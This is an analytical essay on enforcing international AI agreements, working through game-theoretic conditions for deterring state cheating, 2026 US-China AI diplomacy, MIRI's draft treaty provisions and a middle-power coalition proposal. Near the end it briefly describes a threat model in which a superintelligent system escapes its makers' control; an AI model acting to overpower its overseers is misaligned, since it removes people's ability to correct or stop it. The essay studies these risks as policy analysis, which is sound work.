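# Joint punishment of violations in international AI agreements: when advance commitments deter cheating

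## What cheating on an AI agreement would mean, and the arithmetic of deterring it

Under an international AI agreement, states would jointly limit the development of AI that they consider too dangerous to build in a race. The greatest concern is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers and the heads of some AI companies have proposed several such agreements, but no binding one exists. Under any of these proposals, a state that kept its promise while a rival broke it could fall permanently behind in military and economic power, so each government has reason to hold back only if it expects the others to do the same.

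One proposed way to deter cheating is joint punishment. The signatories (the states that have joined the agreement) would commit in advance to punish any violator together, with measures ranging from trade limits to military force. Other proposals would leave each state to respond to a violation alone, by racing again or by sabotaging the violator's project. Skeptics doubt that states would carry out any such threat. How well joint punishment would deter cheating depends on how much a violator stands to gain, how likely the other signatories are to catch it in time, what they would then do, and whether the violator believes they would do it. Elementary game theory relates these quantities to one another.

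### What an agreement might forbid

Many proposals begin with compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that AI systems need for training and use. Signatories could cap the compute for any one training run, or bar developers from keeping chips outside monitored facilities. They could also forbid some kinds of research, particularly using AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats limits on compute and on automated AI research as the most representative proposals so far. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed a related idea in September 2026. *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia*, a column in the Italian newspaper Il Giornale, describes it as a deal with China modeled on the SALT treaties, the Cold War agreements on strategic nuclear arms, with a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

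In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) summarizes Plan A, a scenario from the research group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, both governments disclose how much compute they have, and inspectors check the chips and data centers against those declarations. Developers may train models only in facilities that have passed an audit, and must open their research to scrutiny.

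An agreement's rules determine what a violator would have to hide. A very large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, but a forbidden line of research might need only a small team and a modest cluster. The rules also determine how close a state can lawfully come to the forbidden result. If they prohibit only the final training run, a government can prepare everything else openly and would have to hide only that run.

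### Breaches, exits and outsiders

Defection here means a signatory's breach of the agreed limits. A government can defect secretly, for example by declaring most of its data centers and training a forbidden system in an undeclared one. Its aim is a breakout, a defection that succeeds before the other signatories can respond. Secrecy is useful only because it gains time, so a violation that inspectors discover after the system is finished may be as good for the violator as one they never discover.

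The other signatories know about open defection at once, so it makes sense only for a government that expects them to do nothing, or to respond too weakly or too late. In practice, it may look more like a legal dispute than defiance. A government could claim that a training run falls below the limit, or that the agreement doesn't cover a new technique, and any signatory that wants to avoid a confrontation could choose to agree.

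Arms control treaties commonly let a party withdraw after giving notice, which is three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that left an AI agreement this way would have committed no violation for the others to punish. But it could be much closer to superintelligence when it left than when it joined because, as Gan points out, compute can keep growing during a pause that everyone respects. The drafters would have to decide whether withdrawal should itself trigger a response.

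States that never signed have made no promise, so pressure on them would be coercion rather than enforcement. They could still ruin the agreement by building what its members had given up. Their speed would depend partly on how much they learn from the leading states. ChinaTalk puts Chinese AI about six to seven months behind American AI, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow so closely. On that evidence, a pause among the leading states would also slow the outsiders, who would have fewer new models to learn from, but would not stop them.

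The calculations below best fit a signatory that cheats in secret, because it risks being caught and a penalty could change whether cheating is worth that risk.

### Two games with the same four outcomes

Suppose two states can each comply with a pause or advance their own programs. For either state, there are four possible outcomes, given here with Gan's illustrative values.

| | The rival complies | The rival advances |
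|---|---|---|
| **The state complies** | C = 2.5 (mutual compliance) | S = 0.6 (waiting while the rival advances) |
| **The state advances** | T = 3.2 (an unanswered breakout) | R = 1.0 (an open race) |

Gan derives these numbers from simpler ones. A country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and it gets half of that control if neither country pulls ahead. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If both advance, each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. If only one advances, it gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the country that pauses gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

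None of these values is an estimate. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and calls the other national values illustrative too. Using one fixed set of payoffs makes different conditions comparable, but a different set would change every threshold below.

Because T > C > R > S, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival complies, a state gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by complying. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by complying. Each state therefore does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both complied.

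*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a similar trap under different assumptions. Two countries are racing to be first to build artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that could replace human thinking in nearly all work of economic or military importance. Each chooses once, simultaneously, between a baseline course and an accelerated one that gives less weight to reducing risk. When the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both tend to accelerate. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will succeed first and that both see the benefits and dangers alike. It explains how two governments could get stuck in such a race, but doesn't establish whether Washington and Beijing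 hold these beliefs.

Those beliefs matter, because a modest change in them produces a different game. Suppose that a country racing alone runs the same 40 percent risk of catastrophe as two countries racing each other, instead of 20 percent. In Gan's formula T then drops from 3.2 to 2.2, and S from 0.6 to 0.4. Now C is larger than T, and a state no longer wants to cheat on a rival that complies. (The switch comes when the risk of racing alone passes 34 percent.) Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each state still dreads waiting while the other advances, so it complies only if it trusts the other enough. If p is the probability that the rival complies, then complying is the better choice when

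2.5p + 0.4(1 − p) ≥ 2.2p + 1.0(1 − p),

which works out to p of at least two thirds. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes the same point in words: restraint is rational only for a side that is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

In an assurance game, compliance would depend mainly on monitoring and reassurance, and a penalty would mainly make each side's good conduct easier to believe. In a prisoner's dilemma, perfect trust makes cheating more tempting, because a government gains most by cheating a rival that trusts it. Two governments may also disagree about which game they are in if one fears superintelligence more than the other does. Deterrence has to work on the government that fears superintelligence less, so the rest of the arithmetic uses the prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

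### How likely must detection be?

A state is considering a secret breach while its rival complies. Let q be the detection chance, the probability that the others find the violation in time to answer it. Let F be the penalty, the extra loss that joint punishment imposes on a violator who is caught, beyond the return to a race. A state that cheats and succeeds gets T. A state that cheats and is caught gets R − F. Complying gives C for certain. Cheating does not pay if

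C ≥ q(R − F) + (1 − q)T.

Collecting the terms in q gives q(T − R + F) ≥ T − C, and so

**q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R + F).**

The numerator is the temptation to cheat, which is the gain in payoff from a successful breakout over mutual compliance. The denominator is the difference between the payoffs from succeeding and from getting caught. With Gan's payoffs and no added penalty, the threshold is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent. An added penalty of F = 1 lowers it to 0.7 / 3.2, or about 22 percent.

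A penalty of 1 is severe: it wipes out the full value of an open race to the violator, leaving it with zero. It lowers the chance of detection needed to deter cheating by ten percentage points. A second unit of penalty lowers it by only five more, to about 17 percent. Reaching 10 percent would take a penalty of 4.8, well above the full value of a successful breakout.

A 32 percent chance of detection deters a state even without punishment, because a state caught cheating gets a race worth 1.0 instead of the 3.2 it hoped for. Gan finds the same 32 percent in a fuller model, where inspectors make findings at random times and a finding lets the other country restart its program. Joint punishment therefore adds to an existing deterrent. It helps most where detection is too weak for the prospect of a renewed race to deter cheating by itself, but it can't work without any detection, since no penalty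 falls on a violator whom nobody finds in time.

Deterrence in this sense is also weaker than safety. Gan notes that a breakout attempted at the threshold still succeeds about 68 percent of the time. A government that weighs its chances correctly would find cheating no better than complying, but the condition offers little protection against one that misjudges the odds or cares unusually much about winning.

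F is the penalty the violator expects. If a government thinks there is an even chance that the others will carry out a penalty of 1, F is 0.5, and the chance of detection needed to deter that government goes back up from 22 to 26 percent.

### When the game goes on

The calculation so far treats the breach as a single gamble. But states deal with each other repeatedly, and the prospect of losing future cooperation can deter cheating by itself. Suppose the two states play the same game every round, and each complies until the other defects, then races in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to a payoff one round ahead compared with the same payoff now. A government has a low δ if it is impatient or doubts there will be another round.

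A state that always complies gets C + δC + δ²C and so on, which sums to C / (1 − δ). A state that defects gets T once and R in every later round, or T + δR / (1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ), complying is at least as good if C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, that is, if

**δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).**

With the same payoffs this is again 0.7 / 2.2, or about 0.32. The two thresholds are equal because the calculation for the repeated game has the same form as the one for the one-shot gamble, with δ replacing q as the weight on falling back to the race.

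The required discount factor of 0.32 depends on assumptions that are less likely to hold for superintelligence than for tariffs or fishing quotas. If they do hold, the requirement looks easy to meet, because a government could value next year's payoff at a third of this year's and still comply.

The first assumption is that the game continues after a breakout. If a breakout put the violator permanently in control, it would collect 3.2 in every later round, and no amount of patience would make the 2.5 from complying more attractive. If a breakout is instead decisive with probability b and otherwise leads back to the race, the condition becomes δ(1 − b) ≥ 0.32, so even a perfectly patient state would cheat once b passed 68 percent. Gan's payoffs belong to a game that ends in a final outcome, so treating them as yearly income is a simplification that makes the agreement look easier to sustain.

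The rule also works only if the other side sees the defection. If detection takes n rounds, the violator receives T in each of them, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.32. With a delay of four rounds, δ must be at least 0.75, and with twelve rounds at least 0.91, so when detection is slow, the rule deters only governments that are much more patient.

Finally, the would-be violator has to believe that the others will carry out their threat to return to the race and stay in it, even though each round of racing leaves them 1.5 worse off than renewed compliance would.

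### What makes a threat credible

A threat is credible if its maker would prefer to carry it out should the time come. One can test this by reasoning backward from the last decision. One works out what a purely self-interested government would choose there, then takes that choice as given when analyzing the decision before it.

A state that has just caught its rival cheating can restart its own program, which is worth 1.0, or keep waiting, which is worth 0.6. It will restart, and the rival can foresee this, so the threat of a renewed race is credible. Gan, drawing on Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining, explains that restarting is the better choice when the strategic position it recovers (1.2 in the example) is worth more than the additional development cost and the additional danger of a two-sided race (0.8 together).

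If the rival of the state caught cheating put the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race above about 53 percent, instead of Gan's 40 percent, it would do better to wait, and its threat to restart the race would not be credible. So the governments most alarmed about superintelligence, which have the strongest reasons to want an agreement, are also the least believable when they threaten to go back to racing.

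The penalty F is harder to make credible than the threat to restart the race. Suppose that imposing it lowers the punishing state's payoff by 0.2, through lost trade or the risk of war. Restarting the race without punishing gives that state 1.0, and doing both gives it 0.8. Punishment can't undo the breach, so a government that looks only ahead will not punish. The violator expects this and sets F to zero in its own calculation, which raises the probability of detection needed to deter cheating from 22 percent back to 32 percent. With many signatories, each also has reason to leave the punishing to others.

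There are two ways around this. One is prevention, which means stopping the forbidden project from succeeding rather than punishing the violator. A state may gain more from prevention than it loses, because halting a rival's project protects its own position. The other is precommitment, in which signatories act before any violation to make their later response more certain, either by removing options or by making it more harmful to themselves to back down. In the example, a signatory that would lose more than 0.2 by backing down would rather punish. The case for binding signatories in advance, and the draft treaty texts that would do it, depend on changing this final decision about whether to punish.

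Backward reasoning also raises a problem for any pause with a fixed end date. If both governments know when the agreement expires and expect an unrestrained race afterward, neither has future cooperation to lose in the final round, so both cheat. Since both expect this, they have no future cooperation to protect in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The 2040 restart under Plan A would raise this problem unless the two sides expected some restraint to continue afterward or could catch cheating quickly enough within each round.

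### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding treaty limits how far or how fast states may develop AI, so there is nothing yet for a penalty to enforce. The United States and China have come closest to official cooperation, and their agreement concerns communication. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that at a summit in Washington in late September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls this the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the two leaders accepted no limit on building superintelligence in the narrower sense.

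Trump ruled out such limits in the same week, saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and leads China by at least a year, according to CBS News. R is worth more to a government that expects to win an open race than it is in Gan's symmetrical payoffs, so that government sees less to gain from an agreement. Two days before the summit, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to work together against misuse of the technology.

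On September 29 six American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies accepted internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties or enforcement mechanism and leaves open who will choose the auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a follow-up meeting on December 3 the companies agreed to hire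 an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first board review of compliance by January 31, 2027. The accord covers the conduct of firms in one country and contains no promises between states.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue with China had begun and that the two countries were establishing the warning channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Later that month, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. None of the written statements from the talks include this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither side has explained how it would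 work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Il Giornale reports that Trump again rejected global rules at Shenzhen but soon afterward spoke of "common guardrails" with China.

Wider forums have moved more slowly. At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* also reports that French President Emmanuel Macron suggested requiring companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government have signed, before they get access to markets. Several states could impose that penalty together, though it would be for refusing to join, not for cheating. The UN has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, and Goldberg's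 *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes a recent setback in its efforts to negotiate a binding treaty on them.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope for now that Washington and Beijing will accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. His Foreign Affairs essay *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), which appeared in Greek on December 3, proposes what he sees as the realistic near-term option, a new international body to set AI standards, similar to the boards that oversee global finance.

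## The case for binding signatories in advance to punish together

The understandings that Washington and Beijing reached in 2026 do not commit either country to act if the other violates them. Supporters of joint punishment think that an AI agreement would need such a commitment from the start. Without one, a state that catches its rival cheating does better by not punishing (1.0, against 0.8 for punishing, in the running example), and the rival can foresee this. Supporters therefore want signatories to bind themselves to punish before any breach occurs, while all of them still gain from deterring one.

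They see the commitment as cheap, because nobody has to carry out a threat that deters. Suppose the signatories would still face a 10 percent chance of having to punish someone, at a cost of 0.2 each. The expected cost is 0.02. Mutual compliance is worth 1.5 more to each state than an open race, so the commitment pays for itself if it makes the agreement about 1.3 percentage points more likely to hold. (This leaves out the risk of punishing a state that has not cheated.)

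### Limiting one's own later choices

The idea comes from Thomas Schelling. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, traces it to the 1950s, when the United States had made security commitments around the world and needed other governments to believe that it would go to war over them. Schelling argued that a state can make a commitment more credible by tying its own hands, so that it can't easily back out later. The usual illustration is an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that its enemy can no longer hope to frighten it into retreat. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, quote Schelling as saying that a state's ability to hold back an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself".

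In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways that a government might make others believe it. Leaders can tie their hands by creating penalties that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. His main example is audience costs, the penalty a leader suffers at home for backing down. Leaders can also sink costs, which means taking an action, such as mobilizing troops, that is expensive now whatever happens afterward.

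The running example shows why the difference matters here. Let k be the cost of punishing, which is 0.2, and let B be what a state would lose by backing down after it had promised to punish. It will punish if 1.0 − k ≥ 1.0 − B, that is, if

**B ≥ k.**

Unlike a sunk cost, tying hands raises B, so it can change the decision. If the state has already spent 0.1 on enforcement, it gets 0.7 by punishing and 0.9 by not punishing, so the gap is still 0.2. But the rival may learn from the spending how much the state values the agreement. A government that expected to gain only 0.3 from preserving the agreement would not spend 0.5 to protect it, so one that does spend 0.5 must value it more highly. Many real measures both sink costs and tie hands. Patell and Guest point out that mobilizing troops costs money at once and also changes how a later fight would go.

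A violator will rarely know exactly how much the other state would lose by punishing it. Suppose it thinks this loss, k, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, and that the penalty would be 1. If the other state would lose nothing by backing down, the violator expects no punishment, and deterring it takes a 32 percent chance of detection. If the other state would lose 0.1 by backing down, there is a 25 percent chance that it would rather punish (F = 0.25), and the required chance of detection falls to 29 percent. If it would lose 0.3, F is 0.75 and the required chance is 24 percent. A commitment can therefore help deter cheating without being unbreakable, but a weak one adds little.

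### Devices that would change the decision

The most familiar way to bind signatories is a treaty duty to punish violations. Once a government has ratified the treaty, failing to respond to a violation is itself a breach. Drawing on Fearon's distinction, Martin (2010) writes in *International Institutions* that institutions may influence states by creating commitments or by serving as costly signals. A treaty could do both, since ratification takes political effort and a later breach would damage the government's reputation.

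Leaders may lose little by breaking such a commitment. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. They also warn that a government's aims can change with its personnel, so a sincere signal from one administration may be a poor guide to the next. They are writing about a different promise, an American pledge not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. Voters might care more about a pledge to punish a rival that has cheated, but a change of government could weaken that pledge just as much.

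Domestic law could partly solve the problem of changing governments. A legislature could require the executive to cut off chip exports to any state that inspectors had found in violation. A president who wanted to spare the violator would have to break the law or persuade the legislature to repeal it, and either would take time and attract attention. A waiver clause would let the president spare the violator without doing either. States often pass laws to carry out arms control treaties, as the United States did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, but those laws mostly restrain a country's own firms and citizens.

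An automatic trigger makes punishment the default. The penalty begins once a specified event has occurred, and a reluctant state has to win a vote to stop it, as with the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. Under an ordinary sanctions clause, there is no penalty unless governments act, and a single reluctant state may be able to hold up the rest. Someone still has to certify that the event has occurred, so much of the political pressure would shift to the certifier, and the effects of a mistaken finding would be harder to contain.

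States could also put assets in escrow, an option Patell and Guest discuss. A state would forfeit the assets if it broke its promise and recover them if it kept it. A deposit could back a promise to punish, and a signatory would rather join the sanctions if it would lose more than 0.2 of its deposit by staying out. A deposit could also back the promise to comply. The other signatories would then not lose anything by punishing a violation, because the holder would keep the deposit.

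The terms of forfeiture make a large difference. Suppose that each state deposits something worth d. If a violator forfeits it only when the others catch the breach in time, d works like any other penalty, and the condition is q ≥ 0.7 / (2.2 + d). If the violator forfeits it after a successful breakout too, the condition becomes

**q ≥ (0.7 − d) / 2.2.**

For a deposit of 0.3, the first rule requires a 28 percent chance of timely detection and the second only 18 percent. At 0.7, the second rule would deter cheating without any timely detection. But this works only if a state that had just won the race still cared about its deposit. Patell and Guest suspect it might not, because sums that look very large today could seem trivial after enormous AI-driven growth.

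Finally, signatories could prepare in advance so that punishing a violator costs them less. Patell and Guest borrow an example from the political scientist Kai Quek. A state that builds bomb shelters pays for them immediately, but recovers some of the expense if war comes because it suffers fewer losses. Signatories that might have to impose sanctions could similarly arrange other suppliers before any dispute. If that cut the cost of punishing from 0.2 to 0.05, even mild embarrassment about backing down would be enough to make punishing the better choice.

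### A draft treaty and its dispute process

The most detailed texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They go back to a 2023 TIME op-ed in which MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international agreement, according to Abecassis, a member of the drafting team. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law, and they offer the text as an illustration.

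The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It would also require states to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility open to inspectors. Under Article II, anyone who trains above the limits without authorization would count as trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser wouldn't have to prove a motive. A new agency would run the system under a council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats but no veto, and most decisions would take a simple majority.

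Article XI covers disputes. A state that suspects another of a violation notifies that state and the council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council to step in and can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If a majority of the council approves, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. These deadlines are short by the standards of arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modeled the procedure, allows ten days for a reply.

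If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or tighter limits, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the stronger measures in Article XII. It doesn't have to do any of these, and if it calls for sanctions, each government can still decide whether to impose them. Article XI could quickly produce an authoritative finding of guilt, which would make the violation more embarrassing to ignore, but it sets no penalty that a violator could be sure of in advance.

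### Permission to act

Article XII covers what the drafters call Protective Actions, which count as prevention in the terms used here. They include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chip clusters, and military strikes on AI hardware or the facilities that support it. The drafters justify them by the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that superintelligence could arrive so fast that self-defense might have to come first.

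A signatory may act on credible evidence that a state or other actor is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or imminently intends to, even if that actor has not signed the treaty. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the signatory must first try milder steps, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians and publicly explain which activities it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not use the operation to seize territory or change a regime.

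Two further provisions affect what a state risks by taking Protective Action. Signatories promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. A state that had already broken the treaty's central promise might well break this one too, but bystanders would have less reason to side with it. The council also reviews every action afterward, and can apply the measures in Article XI to the state that acted if it finds the action unnecessary or disproportionate. The review should discourage abuse, but it also gives a state acting in good faith reason to worry about being punished.

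The treaty provides that a state "may undertake" these actions, so a signatory that did nothing would break no rule. Article I requires each party to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against states outside the treaty, but a government could meet that duty by standing aside. MIRI's *Summary* of a later version confirms that signatories would not be obliged to enforce the ban on non-signatories.

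Article XII is therefore a weak precommitment. It doesn't rule out or penalize doing nothing, so B stays close to zero. But it lowers k, because a state that acts has legal cover and less to fear from third parties. That should make a response more likely, though not from a government that wanted to avoid the confrontation anyway. A firmer version could keep force optional but make milder steps compulsory, for example by requiring every signatory to stop chip exports within days of a finding.

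The drafters have some reason to think that permission might be enough, because prevention can benefit the state that carries it out. Suppose a Protective Action restores mutual compliance, worth 2.5, with probability s, and otherwise leaves both states in a race worth 1.0. Before its costs, acting is then worth 1.5s more than racing. With an even chance of success, a state would accept costs of up to 0.75, nearly four times the cost of punishment in the example. States would have this motive even without a treaty. It also depends on the action having a fair chance of working, and MIRI concedes that states with their own hardware might join the race if they were not certain of stopping an unsanctioned project.

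Two MIRI publications from November 2025 differ somewhat on how much deterrence can do. In its report that month, which contains a nearly identical Article XII, MIRI calls the deterrence regime core to the agreement and defends stating it openly, where similar treaties leave it implicit. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some powerful actors will be too captivated by the prize for any threat to work, so the others will have to defeat their projects. The two positions are compatible if Protective Actions deter governments that weigh the risks and stop those that don't. The second group is a good reason to prefer actions that prevent development over actions meant to inflict pain, because a government can't use a destroyed data center, whatever it believes about superintelligence.

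### Leaving the treaty without escaping it

The treaty has no end date, but Article XV lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must give twelve months' notice, four times the period in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it must help the agency make sure that the state will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, it remains exposed to Protective Actions.

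A government leaving in order to build superintelligence would have every reason to refuse. But it would still be a party during the notice year, so refusing would be an open violation, giving the others clear evidence early on. They would still have to respond, and the drafters' own precedent is not encouraging. The Security Council sanctioned North Korea in 2006, after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon, but North Korea continued its nuclear program.

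In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) mention stronger barriers that they chose to leave out of their proposed agreement. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's. Manufacturers could build new chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licenses. Or states could place important AI facilities in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left.

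These devices would bind states much more tightly than anything in the articles. The licensing scheme is especially close to Schelling's idea, because the other signatories could disable a violator's licensed chips by declining to renew their approval, without sending aircraft or organizing an embargo. But such devices would also leave every signatory vulnerable to a partner that acted in bad faith or by mistake, which may be why the drafters kept to what they call minimal methods.

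### A council of two

The November 2025 report, the later version of MIRI's treaty, differs mainly in who decides. Its council would begin with just the United States and China, rather than fifteen states, but could expand. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. The report argues that no agreement could work without these two countries, and that fewer decision makers can respond more quickly.

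This arrangement could be powerful against a third country that cheated. The United States and China, the two largest economies, would need only each other's consent to find a violation, and few governments could withstand pressure from both. But either of them could block a challenge inspection or a finding of violation against itself, because both require consensus and the text makes no exception for a council member under suspicion.

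Scher and colleagues have a partial answer. The United States and China would each keep their own intelligence effort and receive all the information that the technical body collects, so neither would depend on the council to learn what the other was doing. Article XII also doesn't require a vote before a state acts. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from taking whatever steps it considers necessary for its security. Enforcement between the two leading powers could therefore stop being collective, with each monitoring the other under a treaty that permits either to strike.

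The council of two could also loosen the commitment more easily, because it could amend the agreement by its own consensus. Under the draft on If Anyone Builds It, an amendment would fail if a single party objected. A promise to punish is less binding if the two governments that made it can rewrite it after a violation.

### A coalition without the superpowers

By contrast, a 2025 proposal assumes no help from Washington or Beijing at the start. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* attributes it to two AI safety organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI. The proposal is for middle powers, states that can neither seriously compete in a race to superintelligence nor stop the leaders on their own. By default, such a state may have to ally itself with one superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, a strategy the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager". The state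 would also have to hope that the superpower can keep its AI under control.

The agreement's members would use trade to draw other countries into a verification system, possibly the one in MIRI's articles. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a country outside the system pursued more dangerous research, members would increase penalties in stages, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and eventually complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and recognize one another's right to use force in self-defense.

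Members would agree in advance which research crosses each red line and which countermeasure follows, and then impose it together. Acting together makes the threat more predictable and spreads any retaliation across the coalition, so a superpower couldn't single out one small country. In the terms of the example, each member's k falls, and B rises because a member that failed to join an agreed measure would be breaking its word. Some members would still be tempted to leave the punishing to others, especially if a superpower they depend on pressured them.

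The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. States that signed early would therefore not have to pay for sanctions too weak to matter, or provoke a superpower when few other states had joined. Rich middle powers could not meet the population requirement by themselves. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have only about a tenth of the world's people.

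Supporters hope that membership would then keep growing, because each new member would increase the economic harm of staying outside. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would face the rest of the world alone. Supporters admit that this depends on starting early. Economic isolation might no longer dissuade a superpower that thought superintelligence was within reach, because it might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory. Leicht sees no way that the US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, though he credits the proposal with honesty about how much pressure it would take.

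The table sets the three designs side by side.

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues | Middle-power agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended members** | All major governments | The United States and China first, then others | Middle powers first, with no superpower assumed |
| **Main targets** | Any violator, member or not | Any violator, member or not | Countries outside the verification system |
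| **Trigger for penalties** | A majority finding by fifteen states, or one state's credible evidence | A finding by consensus of the council, or one state's credible evidence | Red lines fixed in advance |
| **Economic penalties** | Optional | Optional | Agreed in advance and imposed in unison |
| **Use of force** | Optional | Optional | Optional, as self-defense |

The middle-power agreement comes closest to a precommitment, because its members would fix the economic penalties in advance. But most of its pressure would fall on countries that had promised nothing, and its members have the least leverage over the two states most likely to succeed in a breakout. Scher and colleagues' agreement would include the two governments best able to punish everyone else, but each could block a collective finding against itself. A leader in Washington or Beijing considering cheating under that agreement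 would have to estimate F from what the other government, and any state willing to join it, would do without the council.

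## The case for leaving enforcement to each state

Joint punishment needs an institution that can find a violation and governments that will keep their earlier promises to punish it. Some researchers think an AI agreement could manage without either, because every major power would have its own reasons to respond to cheating. Some of them expect a state that has been cheated to resume racing, and think the race is dangerous enough to deter anyone from restarting it. Others expect the powers to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence, whether or not they have signed a treaty.

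### A race that nobody should want to win

In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it. They grant its supporters' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They then ask what those governments should expect from a race.

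Other nuclear powers would probably consider attacking first, because a decisive advantage would have to include a way around nuclear deterrence. A state could escape this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought they could still win. But rivals who did not understand the stakes would contradict the second assumption, a project of that size would be very hard to hide, and the leader may lose a race that its rivals still think they can win.

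A state that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it built. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers. The system would give the state a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when control would be hardest. Whoever ran the system would also gain the same dominance at home that their country gained abroad, so an American victory could end the liberal democracy the project was supposed to defend.

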